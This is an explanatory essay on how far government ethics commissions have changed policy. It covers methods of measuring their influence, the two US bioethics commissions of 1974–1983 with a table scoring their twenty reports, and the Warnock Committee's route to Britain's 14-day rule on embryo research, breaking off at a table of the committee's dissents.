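# Whether government ethics commissions change technology policy, and what this implies for advanced AI

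## What an ethics commission is, and how its influence can be measured

An ethics commission is a body that a government appoints to advise it on a morally contested question, but that cannot make binding rules. Its members are usually doctors, scientists, lawyers, philosophers and people from public life, and it normally produces a report with recommendations. The United States created the first national bioethics commission in 1974, two years after a whistleblower revealed that the Public Health Service had spent forty years observing untreated syphilis in poor African American men in Alabama. France set up a permanent committee in 1983, and in 2005 a UNESCO declaration urged other countries to establish ethics committees. *Taking stock of the availability and functions of National Ethics Committees worldwide* (Hummel, Adam and colleagues, 2021) reports that there were 124 national ethics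 committees in 100 countries by late 2019. Governments have also appointed such panels on nuclear power, automated driving and artificial intelligence.

People who study ethics commissions disagree about how much influence the commissions have. Schwartz (2017), in *A Broader Bioethics*, credits only two reports in four decades of American commissions with an indisputably transformative effect on public policy. One set out principles for research with human subjects, and the other addressed the definition of death. Brian and Cook‐Deegan (2017), in *What's the Use?*, see more successes and add that changing policy is not the only legitimate use of a commission. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a good part of it is about what to count as success.

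### Which bodies count

An ethics commission can only make recommendations for others to act on, whereas a regulator has administrative authority and can enforce its rules. A body's name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) points out that some regulators in the United States are also called commissions, while some purely advisory bodies are called boards or task forces.

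A parliamentary committee consists of elected legislators, who can turn their own conclusions into bills and vote on them. Most ethics commission members hold no elected office, and a legislature that dislikes their report can usually ignore it without giving a reason. A few laws impose a duty to respond, which requires the government to answer the recommendations publicly by a deadline.

An ethics commission deals with policy, while hospital and research ethics committees deal with individual cases. A hospital committee helps doctors and families with a particular patient. A research ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board, judges whether a particular study is acceptable. The similar titles cause confusion. Of the 124 national committees that Hummel and colleagues found, 50 worked on bioethical questions in general, but 41 mainly reviewed research protocols.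 Their list also includes Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which has had some effect on British policy but is not an ethics commission in the sense used here because it is not a government body.

Governments set up an ad hoc commission for one question or a fixed period and then dissolve it. A standing council is permanent and takes up one question after another. The usual example is France's committee, which had issued more than 120 reports by 2017. The president, parliament, government departments, universities and members of the public can all refer questions to it. In *Building the Next Bioethics Commission*, Capron (2017), who directed the staff of an American commission that closed in 1983, calls for the United States to have an open-ended body too. One of his reasons is that once a commission has closed, nobody is left to press for action on its recommendations.

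A permanent council can exist and do very little. *A survey of national ethics and bioethics committees* (Köhler, Reis and Saxena, 2020) found that 21 of the 87 national committees that responded had made no ethics recommendation to their government in 2017. The median committee had issued two reports or opinions. Lack of money partly explains this, since only 12 of the 77 committees that answered the question about staffing had the staff they said they needed. Even so, Köhler and colleagues prefer standing bodies because they can learn from one question to the next. The advantage of an ad hoc commission is that the government can choose every member with a single question in mind.

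### Why governments create them

Politicians create ethics commissions partly because legislators need facts and have no time to collect them. A commission can spend a year or more on one problem, hold hearings and order studies. Gray (1995), in *Bioethics Commissions*, lists this among several purposes, some of them less respectable. Politicians also create commissions when they have to do something and cannot agree on what.

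The case for a commission is easiest to see in a deadlock, and the clearest example of how one can break it comes from outside ethics. Every member of the US Congress wanted to keep the military base in his or her own district, although most agreed that the country had too many. Five times, Congress had a commission draw up a list of bases to close, then considered the list under special fast procedures. Members did not have to single out a colleague's base and could not easily save their own. A moral dispute is harder to settle this way because the two sides want different things, whereas members of Congress wanted the same thing for different districts. In a moral dispute, a commission can offer a text that people with opposed views have already signed.

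A panel can also give a government political cover, letting it take credit for a popular result and shift the blame for an unpopular one. President Clinton got cover in a different way from a panel that the National Institutes of Health had convened on embryo research. In 1994 the panel recommended, among other things, that scientists be allowed to create embryos for research under certain conditions. Clinton rejected that recommendation within hours. According to Brian and Cook‐Deegan, he used the report to place himself to the right of it while adopting many of its other recommendations.

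The least flattering motive for appointing a commission is delay. Capron calls a commission used this way a "dumping ground" for issues that officials want to be rid of but must appear to take seriously. The Institute of Medicine's *The Spectrum of Societal Responses* (1995) lists "to sanction delays" among the purposes of such bodies. This motive matters when scoring commissions, because a report that nobody acts on still serves the people who appointed the commission if they wanted the subject to go away.

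### What can become of a recommendation

A recommendation can meet roughly five fates:

- The legislature enacts it. Most American states changed their legal definition of death along the lines that a presidential commission proposed in 1981.
- A ministry or agency writes it into regulations, or officials simply start to work that way.
- Nobody acts on it, but later debate starts from it. An American commission on the cost of medical care got nowhere with legislators in the early 1930s, yet Gray found health policy specialists still discussing its work sixty years on.
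- The government rejects it.
- Everyone forgets it. A former staff member of the 1974 commission told Gray that some of its reports "sank like a rock".

The first two fates are forms of adoption, meaning that the recommendation appears in a law, a regulation or official practice. One report can meet several of these fates at once, as Clinton's treatment of the embryo panel shows, and a report's fate can change over time. In 1988 a federal panel found research on transplanting human fetal tissue acceptable with certain safeguards. The Reagan and Bush administrations still refused to fund it, and the Clinton administration lifted the ban in 1993. Someone scoring the panel's influence would have called it a failure in 1990 but might have called it a success in 1994, even though the difference was a new president.

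### Why adoption does not prove influence

A commission's influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Adoption of its recommendations is much easier to see, so people tend to report that and call it influence. The two can differ in several ways.

A government may already intend to legislate when it appoints the panel. When the first American commission reported on fetal research in May 1975, the health department quickly turned its recommendations into proposed regulations. The department had to respond to the report, but the Institute of Medicine judged that the department's own need for regulations on the subject was at least as important a reason for the speed.

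The selection of members can also make a commission look more influential than it is, because the government may adopt advice that matches what it already wanted. Gray notes that officials may pick people whose views they find congenial, and Fossett and Meyer's *Bioethics Panel* describes the extreme case, a commission that rubber-stamps policies the president has already chosen.

Sometimes society has already made up its mind before a commission reports. The Institute of Medicine's *Criteria for Success* (1995) observes that a commission may only have to endorse a consensus that more or less exists already, and gives a 1982 report on informed consent as an example. A cautious commission can also secure a high adoption rate by recommending only what it expects the government to accept.

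Two panels can have the same adoption rate but very different influence. In a hypothetical example, two countries each appoint a panel on a new technology, and each panel makes ten recommendations, of which eight become law, an adoption rate of 80 per cent. In country A, the ministry had drafted a bill containing seven of the eight measures before it chose the panel's members. Parliament would have passed those seven anyway, so the panel made a difference to one of its ten recommendations. In country B, two parties had blocked each other for years, and only two of the eight measures had the votes to pass without the panel, so the panel made a difference to six of its ten.

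If a panel makes *n* recommendations, the government adopts *m* of them, and it would have adopted *c* of those *m* without any panel, then the adoption rate is *m*/*n* and the influence is (*m* − *c*)/*n*. Panel A's influence is therefore (8 − 7)/10, or 10 per cent, and panel B's is (8 − 2)/10, or 60 per cent.

Anyone can count *n* and *m* from published documents, but *c* depends on what would have happened without the panel. Suppose a sceptic thinks the parties in country B were close to a deal and would have passed five of the eight measures by themselves. On that estimate, Panel B's influence drops to 30 per cent, and no document will show who is right. The formula is also crude, because it gives a trivial recommendation the same weight as a central one and gives no credit to a panel that only brought a law forward by ten years.

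Counting adopted recommendations also misses influence that a commission has in other ways. In 1980 the main American religious organisations warned the White House about the genetic engineering of human beings. A commission took up the subject, and Capron, who led its staff at the time, credits the resulting report with calming the worst fears and protecting the field from draconian laws. If he is right, the report's most important effect was to keep Congress from passing those laws. But he is not a neutral witness, and the absence of such laws is weak evidence that the report prevented them.

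### How researchers try to measure it

The easiest method is to count citations. Gray did this for two American commissions, searching databases of news, court cases, regulations, medical journals and law reviews. The counts show which reports people kept using, but they depend heavily on what the databases contain. Gray's did not cover state legislation, so the counts understated the influence of the report on the definition of death, which mainly affected state law. Some of the databases also began years after the earlier commission had finished. And a citation counts the same whether a judge is relying on the report or a scholar is attacking it.

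A method closer to policy is to list a commission's recommendations and look for each one in later laws and rules. The National Academy of Sciences cites one such study, Elisa Eiseman's work for the research organisation RAND on the commission that advised President Clinton. This method gives *m* and *n* but not *c*. It works less well for commissions that set out competing moral positions but recommend little, because they leave little to track. The result also depends on when the researcher stops looking, as the fetal tissue panel showed.

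Another approach is to ask former members and staff, who know which arguments mattered and what they were trying to achieve, information that no database holds. But they are judging their own work, often years later, and those who answer may not be typical. When Gray wrote to 18 former members of one commission, five replied. He discloses that he had worked on the staff of one of the two commissions he studied and advised the other, and he kept his own ratings out of the results. Asking outsiders is a partial remedy. The Office of Technology Assessment, a former advisory agency of Congress, used a method that measures reputation as much as effect. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (1995), it relied on the prevailing view among its study's participants and advisers, and on whether recommendations had prompted legislation.

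The only method that addresses *c* directly is to reconstruct the decision from drafts, minutes, correspondence and parliamentary debates. If a ministry's draft from before the commission already contains the measure, the commission did not originate it. If ministers opposed the measure until the report came out and then supported it, the case for influence is strong. Each case takes a lot of work, and governments keep many of the relevant papers closed. Officials who have already decided may also cite a report to make the decision look better justified. A few well-reconstructed cases are also weak evidence about commissions in general, so the political scientist Jordan Tama tried to fill this gap by comparing many commissions statistically.

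None of these methods yields a score that everyone would accept, and the Institute of Medicine thought none could. It suggested scoring commissions somewhat as diving judges score divers, with more credit for harder tasks. That seems fair to the commissioners, but it measures how well they performed rather than whether policy changed.

### Is changing policy the right test?

Drawing on democratic theory, Albert Dzur and Daniel Levin argued in 2004 that the usual measures of influence leave out much of what commissions are for. A commission is also a public forum, so one should ask whether it addressed the concerns of ordinary people, learned how they resolve moral questions in health care, and followed public opinion on its subjects. On this view, a commission could be valuable even if the legislature rejected all its proposals. Dzur and Levin pointed out that bioethics began as a reform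 movement that brought wider social values into medicine, and they took the major American social-issue commissions of the 1960s as a model.

Summer Johnson's *Multiple Roles and Successes in Public Bioethics* (2006) replied that this was too narrow. It argued that commissions have several functions and a moral obligation to fulfil their mandate, the written charge specifying what they must study, by when and for whom. Gray's account of one report from the 1970s illustrates how failing to achieve a task can outweigh other successes. The report recommended new regulations for research on people in mental institutions, but they were never adopted. Former members and staff who still thought the recommendations sound considered the report a failure for that reason. Good public discussion does not make up for such a failure if the commission's task was to change the rules.

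Dzur and Levin answered that the two roles are often compatible, since a commission that draws public attention to an issue also helps to set the political agenda. This is plausible, but how a commission should be judged depends on its mandate. It makes little sense to fault a report for producing no law if the commission was set up to educate the public, though that criticism is fair if it was set up to propose rules. Public debate counts as evidence that commissions change policy only if someone can show that it altered a later decision.

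The forum test is not easy to pass either. Of the 87 committees that Köhler and colleagues surveyed, only 29 used public consultations in preparing their work. Thirty-one neither issued press releases nor worked with broadcasters. More than half estimated that their country's media had covered fewer than a quarter of the topics they worked on in 2017.

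## Two American commissions on medical research and care, 1974–1983

The first two national bioethics commissions in the United States issued ten reports each, and a later study traced what happened to all twenty. The National Commission worked from 1974 to 1978 and dealt mainly with experiments on people. The President's Commission worked from 1980 to 1983 and also covered medical care. Some of their reports changed federal rules or state laws. Others were forgotten almost immediately, although largely the same people had written them.

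### How Congress set up the National Commission

The syphilis study in Alabama did the most to push Congress to act. The Public Health Service had recruited about 600 men, more than 400 of whom had the disease. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy* (1993), the service denied them penicillin long after 1945, by which time it was clearly the preferred drug. It also told draft boards not to call the men up, because army doctors would have treated them. In other scandals, researchers had injected cancer cells into patients at a hospital in Brooklyn and had deliberately given hepatitis to residents of a New York institution for people with intellectual disabilities.

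Congress was also divided over research on fetuses, a dispute tied to abortion. Senators Edward Kennedy and James Buckley worked out a compromise that became part of the *National Research Act* (1974). The act barred the health department from conducting or funding research on a living fetus, except to help that fetus survive, until a new commission made its recommendations. The moratorium would then end, whatever the commission recommended. Supporters of the research therefore had a reason to want a quick report, while opponents had a chance of winning lasting restrictions.

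The Act also settled how the commission would work:

- The Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare appointed eleven members, who served until the commission closed. Exactly five had to have done research involving human subjects, so researchers were one short of a majority.
- The members chose their own chair.
- They had four months to report on fetal research and two years for everything else. Congress later added a third year.
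- The Secretary had a duty to respond to their recommendations.

The Secretary had to respond to recommendations in two stages. Within 60 days of receiving one, he had to publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invite comments. Within another 180 days, he had to decide whether the proposed action was appropriate. If he thought it was, he had to take it "as expeditiously as is feasible". If not, he had to publish his refusal "together with an adequate statement of the reasons for his determination". The Act set no penalty for ignoring this duty. The duty also did not cover one of the commission's tasks, a broad "special study" of advances in biomedical science that Senator Walter Mondale had wanted.

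### From reports to federal rules

The National Commission had to start with its most divisive subject. Its members elected Kenneth Ryan, head of obstetrics and gynaecology at Harvard Medical School, as chair. Another member, David Louisell, was a law professor deeply opposed to abortion. Gray, a staff member, describes monthly two-day meetings with a dinner on the Friday night, and thinks the dinners helped people who disagreed strongly to work together.

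The commissioners also had to win their independence. The commission sat inside the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, whose research it was supposed to judge. The NIH had made one of its own officials the commission's executive director, and within months the commissioners asked him to resign. After that, it was clear that the members ran the commission, and they often went through staff drafts line by line.

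In August 1975, three months after the report on fetal research came out, the department published regulations based on it. The Office of Technology Assessment calls this speed startling and attributes it to the department's duty to respond. Gray also considers the duty particularly important for this commission's proposals on regulations. When he asked former members and staff why reports had succeeded, nobody mentioned the duty, but he suspects that they had come to take it for granted.

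Reports on research with children and with prisoners also led to federal regulations. Former members and staff praised the report on children for its clear reasoning and for new distinctions, such as that between legal consent and a child's own assent. Half of Gray's respondents thought the report on prisoners had been critical for policy, mainly because research on prisoners ended, and they disagreed about whether that was good. But the department's rules did not cover most of this research, which drug companies and other federal agencies funded, so the report can hardly have ended it through those rules alone.

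The commission's work on institutional review boards, the committees that approve or reject individual studies, shows how easy it is to give a commission too much credit. The Act that created the commission already required any institution applying for research money to have a board. *Protection of Human Subjects* (1978), the notice in which the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published the commission's report on the boards, mentions that the department had issued basic rules on human subjects in May 1974. That was six weeks before the Act, and the department had said at the time that more protections would follow. The commission studied how the boards worked and recommended improvements, and its former members and staff mostly claim only that it strengthened an existing system.

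The *Belmont Report* of 1978 has a better claim to influence. Congress had asked the commission to identify the basic ethical principles for research on human subjects, and the report names three:

- Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves, and protecting those who cannot.
- Beneficence means keeping the harm of research low and its benefits high.
- Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

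The principles closely match topics the Act had required the commission to consider: informed consent, the weighing of risks against benefits, and the selection of subjects.

Unlike the reports on fetuses and children, the *Belmont Report* did not propose specific rules, but the regulations came to refer to it. Almost forty years after the commission closed, the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) still let agency heads waive parts of the rules for some research only if the alternative procedures were "consistent with the principles of the Belmont Report". All twelve of the former members and staff who answered Gray said the report had significantly affected bioethics, though some worried that people now recited the principles as a "mantra". The department was already writing rules when the commission began and would probably have written more even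 without it, but the three principles, and the habit of justifying rules by them, came from the commission.

### The President's Commission

Congress set up the second commission in November 1978 with a different structure. Under the *Public Health Service Act*, the president appointed its eleven members to staggered terms and, with the Senate's consent, chose the chair. The law assigned the commission topics including the definition of death, informed consent, genetic testing and unequal access to health care, and let it add others. It also required every federal agency that received a recommendation to respond, with the same deadlines.

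The staggered terms caused a lot of turnover. *Summing Up* (1983), the final report of the President's Commission, lists 21 people who had held the eleven seats. One left after a few weeks because the law barred full-time federal employees, and another soon took a job at the Justice Department. The new president, Ronald Reagan, replaced eight of the eleven members during 1982, the commission's last full year. Only three members, including the chair, served from beginning to end.

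The staff provided the continuity. The chair, Morris Abram, was a lawyer who had helped Jimmy Carter win the presidency. He knew about experimental medicine mainly as a patient, and Gray calls him "essentially an informed layperson" on most of the issues. Abram hired Alexander Capron, already a national authority on law and medicine, to direct the staff. Capron recruited philosophers, lawyers, doctors and social scientists who had made careers in the field. About twenty people worked for the commission at any one time. The President's Commission staff developed the ideas and then tried to persuade the commissioners to accept them, whereas the National Commission staff had written down what the commissioners agreed among themselves.

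*Defining Death* (1981) was the commission's first report and the one that most clearly changed the law. Machines could by then keep a patient's heart and lungs working after the brain had stopped, and the law was unclear on whether such a patient was alive. State law governs this, so a recommendation to federal officials would have achieved little. The commission instead backed a short model statute, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, which it had worked out with national organisations of doctors and lawyers. Under the act, a person is dead once either breathing and circulation or all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped. State legislators could pass the text more or less as written, and most states adopted the change.

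It is harder to say how much of this the commission caused. A respondent to Gray wrote that it had "accelerated statutory uniformity", which seems about right. Another complained that the commission was determined to uphold an emerging consensus "whether or not it had any theoretical basis". If a consensus was already emerging, many states would probably have changed their laws in time. The commission sped up the change and provided a common wording. It was also lucky in its timing. The report appeared on the day that opponents of abortion introduced a constitutional amendment defining the beginning of human life, and that evening Capron's team was on national television explaining the definition of death.

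A second report, *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment* (1983), grew out of the work on death, though Congress had not asked for it. It dealt with when patients, families and doctors may stop or refuse treatment that keeps someone alive. It was written more for courts, hospitals and doctors than for federal agencies, and courts in particular used it heavily.

The commission's biggest effect on federal rules came from a little-remembered report. *Protecting Human Subjects* (1981) recommended that all federal agencies adopt the same rules for research on people. They did so ten years later. The common rule, published in the Federal Register, covered agencies as different as the Department of Defense, NASA and the Department of Agriculture.

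### Gray's comparison of the twenty reports

In 1993 Gray set out to explain why some of these reports had mattered and others had not. Commissions differ in members, powers, money, subject and political moment all at once, so it is hard to learn much by comparing one with another. Comparing the reports of a single commission removes many of these differences. The National Commission had the same chair and small staff throughout, and its membership barely changed. So if its report on fetuses changed the rules and its report on health services had no effect, the explanation probably lies in the subject or in how the commission handled it.

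This method works less well for the President's Commission, because its members came and went and most of its staff specialised in particular reports. It also reveals little about the effects of features that all of a commission's reports shared. For example, the same elected chair led the work on both the successful and the unsuccessful reports, so comparing them cannot show whether electing him helped.

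Gray used citation searches and a survey. He sent questionnaires to former commissioners and to the staff who had done most to draft the reports. Six of the nine living members of the National Commission replied, as did six of its seven staff. Five of the President's Commission's 18 members replied, as did nine of its 12 staff. Gray takes the poor response from its members as a sign that the staff, not the commissioners, had felt responsible for the work. That is plausible, but the poor response also means that the staff's opinion dominates the results. Gray had worked for both commissions, and he acknowledges that his methods were unlikely to bring out the harshest critics.

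Gray asked respondents which reports had a critical impact on public policy and which were gathering dust. The table below shows how many people named each report in answer to each question. Twelve people answered for the National Commission and fourteen for the President's Commission. The last column gives Gray's overall verdict.

| Commission | Report | Critical for policy | Gathering dust | Verdict |
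|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | Research on the fetus | 11 | 1 | Success |
| National | Institutional review boards | 10 | 0 | Success |
| National | Belmont Report | 9 | 0 | Success |
| National | Research involving children | 7 | 0 | Success |
| National | Research involving prisoners | 6 | 0 | Mixed |
| National | Psychosurgery | 4 | 7 | Mixed |
| National | People institutionalised as mentally infirm | 2 | 4 | Mixed |
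| National | Disclosure of research information | 2 | 6 | Failure |
| National | Ethical guidelines for health services | 0 | 10 | Failure |
| National | Special study | 0 | 8 | Failure |
| President's | Deciding to forego life-sustaining treatment | 12 | 0 | Clear success |
| President's | Defining death | 13 | 0 | Partial success |
| President's | Making health care decisions | 6 | 1 | Partial success |
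| President's | Securing access to health care | 4 | 4 | Partial success |
| President's | Splicing life (genetic engineering) | 3 | 2 | Partial success |
| President's | Genetic screening and counselling | 2 | 4 | Partial success |
| President's | Whistleblowing in research | 3 | 6 | Gathered dust |
| President's | Implementing human research regulations | 3 | 5 | Gathered dust |
| President's | Protecting human subjects | 2 | 5 | Gathered dust |
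| President's | Compensating for research injuries | 2 | 7 | Gathered dust |

These verdicts combine a report's effect on policy with the quality of its work, but only the first shows whether commissions change policy. *Defining Death* counts as only a partial success because former staff considered its arguments weak and resented how the director had dealt with objections, although 13 of 14 respondents thought it critical for policy. *Protecting Human Subjects* counts as a dust collector, although the government adopted its central recommendation. Gray found 37 references to it in the Federal Register, far more than to any other report by either commission. He suspects that people drawn to ethical dilemmas found uniform paperwork too dull to remember. Both reports would rate higher if judged only by their effect on policy. By that standard, about half of the National Commission's reports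 had a large effect, as did three or perhaps four of the President's Commission's.

The citation searches broadly agree with the survey. *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment* accounted for 36 of the 52 references to the President's Commission's reports in court cases, three of them in the Supreme Court, and for about 40 per cent of the references in medical journals and law reviews. None of the National Commission's three failures was cited in medical journals or law reviews. Courts mentioned the National Commission most often for its advice on consent forms for the 1976 swine flu vaccine. It never published a report on the subject, but the advice came up when people sued over injuries.

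The National Commission seems to have had more outright successes and more outright failures than the President's Commission. The two are hard to compare, though, because different people judged each one, and many of the President's Commission's former staff were academics who may have judged their old reports by scholarly standards. In a bioethics index, the only database Gray thought fair to both, the National Commission had 234 citations and the President's Commission had 214.

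### Why reports failed

All three of the National Commission's failures lay outside its main subject, research on human beings. One concerned whether the public should be able to see research proposals submitted to the NIH. Congress added that topic in 1976, and the House's *Health Research and Health Services Amendments of 1976* (1976) also gave the question to a second panel. Another was an attempt to apply the Belmont principles to the health services that the department ran. The third was the special study, for which a contractor who had little contact with the commissioners polled experts. The commission wrote ten pages of the thick volume that resulted. Gray compares a commission's mandate to a Christmas tree on which legislators hang their pet projects. The members were chosen with only the main subject in mind, and none of the eleven had particular expertise or interest in these extra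 topics.

The commission's work on psychosurgery, meaning brain surgery to change behaviour or emotions, had a similar problem. Psychosurgery was more a treatment than a kind of research, and some respondents thought surgeons did not regard the commission as an authority on it. Outside interest in the topic made things worse, and activists disrupted one public hearing so badly that it had to end. Medical practice then changed, which made the report largely irrelevant.

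Gray concludes from cases like these that a topic needs a champion, an influential commissioner or staff member who insists that the commission take it seriously. The record of the President's Commission supports him. Its most successful report, *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment*, was on a topic it had chosen itself, while its study of privacy in medicine, which Congress had required, appeared only as a summary in the commission's final volume. But a commission is likely to choose topics that people already want settled. Twelve of the fourteen respondents named outside interest as a major reason for the success of *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment*, so the champion may have mattered less than that interest.

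A report can also have a champion and plenty of evidence and still fail because nobody has the power to carry it out. *Making Health Care Decisions* (1982) argued that doctors should share decisions with their patients, and used a large survey to show that patients wanted this. No minister could order doctors to do so, and legislatures could not easily require it by law. The staff's most realistic hope was to influence medical school teaching. One respondent wrote that "Doctors don't take informed consent seriously", and a well-written report would not change that. *Defining Death* dealt with a question at least as hard, but fifty state legislatures could act on it.

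In two other cases an official had the power to act and chose not to. The National Commission's report on people "institutionalized as mentally infirm" recommended special protections for research subjects in mental hospitals and similar institutions. The department proposed regulations after the commission had closed but never completed them, which the Office of Technology Assessment describes as a violation of the law. Several things had gone wrong. Congress had told the commission to study people in institutions just as the country was moving such patients out of them. The commission was based in the NIH, while most of the money for this research came from other agencies, especially the National Institute of Mental Health. Some respondents also blamed the department for drafting the regulations badly. Finally, the changes needed the cooperation of people who had an interest in the existing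 arrangements, and no sizeable group pushed for the changes.

The President's Commission had much the same experience with *Compensating for Research Injuries* (1982), which examined what society owes people harmed by experiments. Respondents admired the analysis, though some found the recommendations indecisive. The department did not adopt them. The commission had found few injured subjects, so the problem looked less urgent than expected, and what Gray calls the "research establishment" was opposed. Hardly anyone outside the commission pressed the department to act, so inertia was enough to stop the proposal.

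Some of the staff also told Gray that the report failed because the President's Commission, unlike its predecessor, the National Commission, had no law requiring the department to respond to it. They misremembered, because its statute imposed that duty in almost the same words. The recommendations failed even though the department was legally bound to answer them, so the duty cannot be enough to secure adoption. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the duty seemed to work for the National Commission only while that commission existed, and afterwards the department began to ignore it. A law that requires a response but sets no penalty for failing to give one probably depends on somebody noticing the failure and complaining.

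Gray also argues that early reports had the best chance of adoption because the commission was still there to follow up on its recommendations. That fits the fetal report and *Defining Death*, but it fits some of the late reports badly. The National Commission published both the *Belmont Report* and its report on review boards in its final year, and *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment* appeared just before the President's Commission closed. Review boards, courts and hospitals kept using these reports without anyone pressing them, because they needed guidance in their daily work. A late report seems to be at serious risk of being ignored only when its adoption depends on one department that would rather do nothing.

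### Members, staff and independence

The two commissions had different strengths. Asked what had helped each report, respondents from the National Commission mentioned its members 31 times in total and its staff 44 times, while those from the President's Commission mentioned members 14 times and staff 56 times. Gray infers that a strong staff can make up for a weak commission, and that a strong commission can make up for problems with its staff. But when the members led, topics that bored them got cursory treatment. The President's Commission assigned staff to every topic, which may be why none of its reports failed as completely as the special study.

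Gray blames the rotating membership for some of the President's Commission's difficulties. Reagan's appointees arrived as the last group of reports was nearing completion, and several respondents thought they had watered down the one on access to health care. Eight respondents said White House politics had harmed that report. Gray advises giving a commission a fixed life and a fixed membership, then appointing a new one with a new mandate. A permanent council cannot do this, because it has to replace its members sooner or later. He also favours letting members elect their chair, as the National Commission did, since the job then goes to someone they already accept as leader. This is more a reasonable guess than a finding, because there are only two commissions to compare.

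The two main accounts disagree about where to put a commission. Gray thinks the President's Commission benefited considerably from being an independent agency. The Office of Technology Assessment thinks the National Commission succeeded in large part because it sat inside the department it advised and the department had a duty to respond. Both may be right about different reports. When the department controlled the rules, as it did for research on fetuses and children, it helped to be close to the officials who would write them. When other agencies paid for the research, as with patients in mental institutions, being inside the department gave the commission little influence over the people who had to change.

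## Britain's Warnock Committee and the law on embryo research

In July 1978 a woman in England gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe had fertilised her egg in a laboratory dish and then placed the embryo in her womb. The same technique made it possible to keep an embryo in the laboratory instead of transferring it. Scientists wanted to study such embryos, partly to make IVF work more often, and no British law dealt with this research or with the destruction of the embryos afterwards.

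In 1982 the government appointed the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology, usually called the Warnock Committee after its chair, Mary Warnock. It reported in July 1984. Six years later Parliament passed an Act that followed its main recommendations on embryo research, including the 14-day rule, which forbids keeping a human embryo alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days. Few ethics commissions have had their recommendations adopted so completely. But early in those six years, most MPs who voted on the subject wanted to ban the research altogether.

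### The committee and its mandate

The committee had a broad mandate and two years to fulfil it. Ministers asked it to consider developments in fertilisation and embryology, to work out "what policies and safeguards should be applied", and to make recommendations. No law required ministers to respond to the report, whereas the American health secretary had a duty to respond to the National Commission.

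According to Matthews and Gallego Marquez (2019), in *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*, the committee had sixteen members, nine men and seven women. Seven were doctors or scientists, so the professions with the most to gain from research did not have a majority. None of the seven worked directly on IVF. The other members included solicitors, social workers, health service managers and a theologian.

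Warnock was a philosopher who had already led an inquiry into education. She later told BioNews, a newsletter on fertility and genetics, that people who disapproved of embryo research would not have trusted a committee led by a doctor or a scientist, because they thought doctors and scientists had no regard for morality. A lawyer, she said, would have been "a bit suspect too". She thought philosophers made useful chairs because they had no subject matter of their own and were trained to work out what other people meant.

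The committee spent its first year collecting evidence and its second writing its report. At its second meeting, Anne McLaren, a member who directed a Medical Research Council unit on mammalian development, gave the others a seminar on how embryos grow. Warnock wanted them to understand the biology before they chose a limit. She also wanted only proposals that Parliament could pass and the authorities could enforce.

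### What the committee heard

Nearly 300 organisations and individuals working in the field submitted evidence, and members of the public sent another 695 letters and submissions. The committee never published them. For *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence* (2015), Hammond-Browning read the organisations' submissions in the House of Commons Library and found 97 that addressed embryo research. Of these, 36 opposed it, 33 supported it, and 28 took no clear position. Her count is now hard to check, because by 2014 the library had mislaid most of the papers.

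Many opponents believed that the embryo is a person from conception. The Catholic bishops wrote that each new life is that of "a human being with potential", not of a potential human being. Non-religious bodies also objected. The law faculty at the University of Southampton wanted a legal ban, and the Royal College of General Practitioners argued that an embryo cannot consent to an experiment. Hammond-Browning finds this argument futile, because newborn babies cannot consent either and the law lets others consent for them. The National Children's Home, a charity, feared that scientists would start by removing genetic disease and move on to manipulating intelligence.

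Supporters mostly pointed to medical benefits, such as treating infertility and preventing miscarriage or inherited disease. Many wanted strict conditions, though these could conflict. The United Free Church of Scotland would have allowed experiments on spare embryos only if the embryos could still produce a pregnancy. A women's organisation in Colwyn Bay wanted to forbid implanting any embryo that scientists had manipulated.

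Only one submission, from the Council of Reform and Liberal Rabbis, clearly set out the position closest to the committee's own. It argued that an embryo's value rises gradually between conception and birth, so research could be acceptable at the very earliest stages if it aimed to prevent suffering. The committee therefore can't have reached its conclusion by counting submissions. Hammond-Browning suspects that the committee favoured evidence that weighed benefits against harms, but she had no access to its minutes.

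### How the committee arrived at fourteen days

All sixteen members agreed that the law should give the embryo some protection, but they disagreed on why, and on when a human life begins to matter morally. In their report, they left that question open and asked instead "how it is right to treat the human embryo".

The majority reasoned that an embryo deserves more respect than a laboratory animal, but not absolute respect, so its protection may be weighed against the benefits of research. They concluded that research should be legal, but only under licence and for a limited time, and that no embryo used in research should be transferred to a woman. The members also wanted a precise time limit to "allay public anxiety".

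Medical bodies had suggested quite different limits:

- The medical faculty at the University of Glasgow would have ended research before implantation, the stage at which the embryo attaches itself to the womb.
- The British Medical Association proposed 14 days.
- The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Physicians preferred the end of implantation.
- The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists proposed 17 days, when early neural development begins.
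- Lothian Health Board and the Royal College of Physicians of Edinburgh suggested 21 days.

The majority settled on 14 days because the primitive streak normally appears at about that time. The streak is a line of cells that marks the start of the embryo's organisation into a body. McLaren argued for stopping there because until then an embryo can still split into identical twins, so it is arguably not yet one individual. She added that an embryo at that stage has no nervous tissue, so it cannot feel pain.

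The two reasons support different limits. The argument from pain would have allowed research for at least 17 days, and probably longer, because an embryo that has begun to form nerve tissue will not be able to feel anything until much later. Only the argument from twinning supports a limit of about 14 days, and it works only for people who think that an embryo's moral standing depends on its being a single individual.

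The committee had chosen a biological landmark, but Warnock proposed expressing the limit in days because she thought a successful law needed certainty. "Everybody can count up to 14", she told BioNews, and everybody can keep a record. Embryos develop at different speeds, and two scientists looking down a microscope might disagree about whether a streak had appeared, but an inspector can check the number of days in the laboratory's records. Parliament eventually used both tests. According to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which enforces the law, research must stop at 14 days or when the streak appears, whichever comes first.

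Warnock believed that the fixed number was "the only reason" the proposals got through Parliament. It probably helped, since it gave MPs something definite to vote for and defined a crime that a court could recognise. But the number was already in the report when the Commons voted for a ban in 1985, so it can't have been enough on its own.

### The printed dissents

The committee published three dissents with its report, two on embryo research and one on surrogacy (carrying a child for someone else).

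| Dissenters | What they disagreed with |
|---|---|
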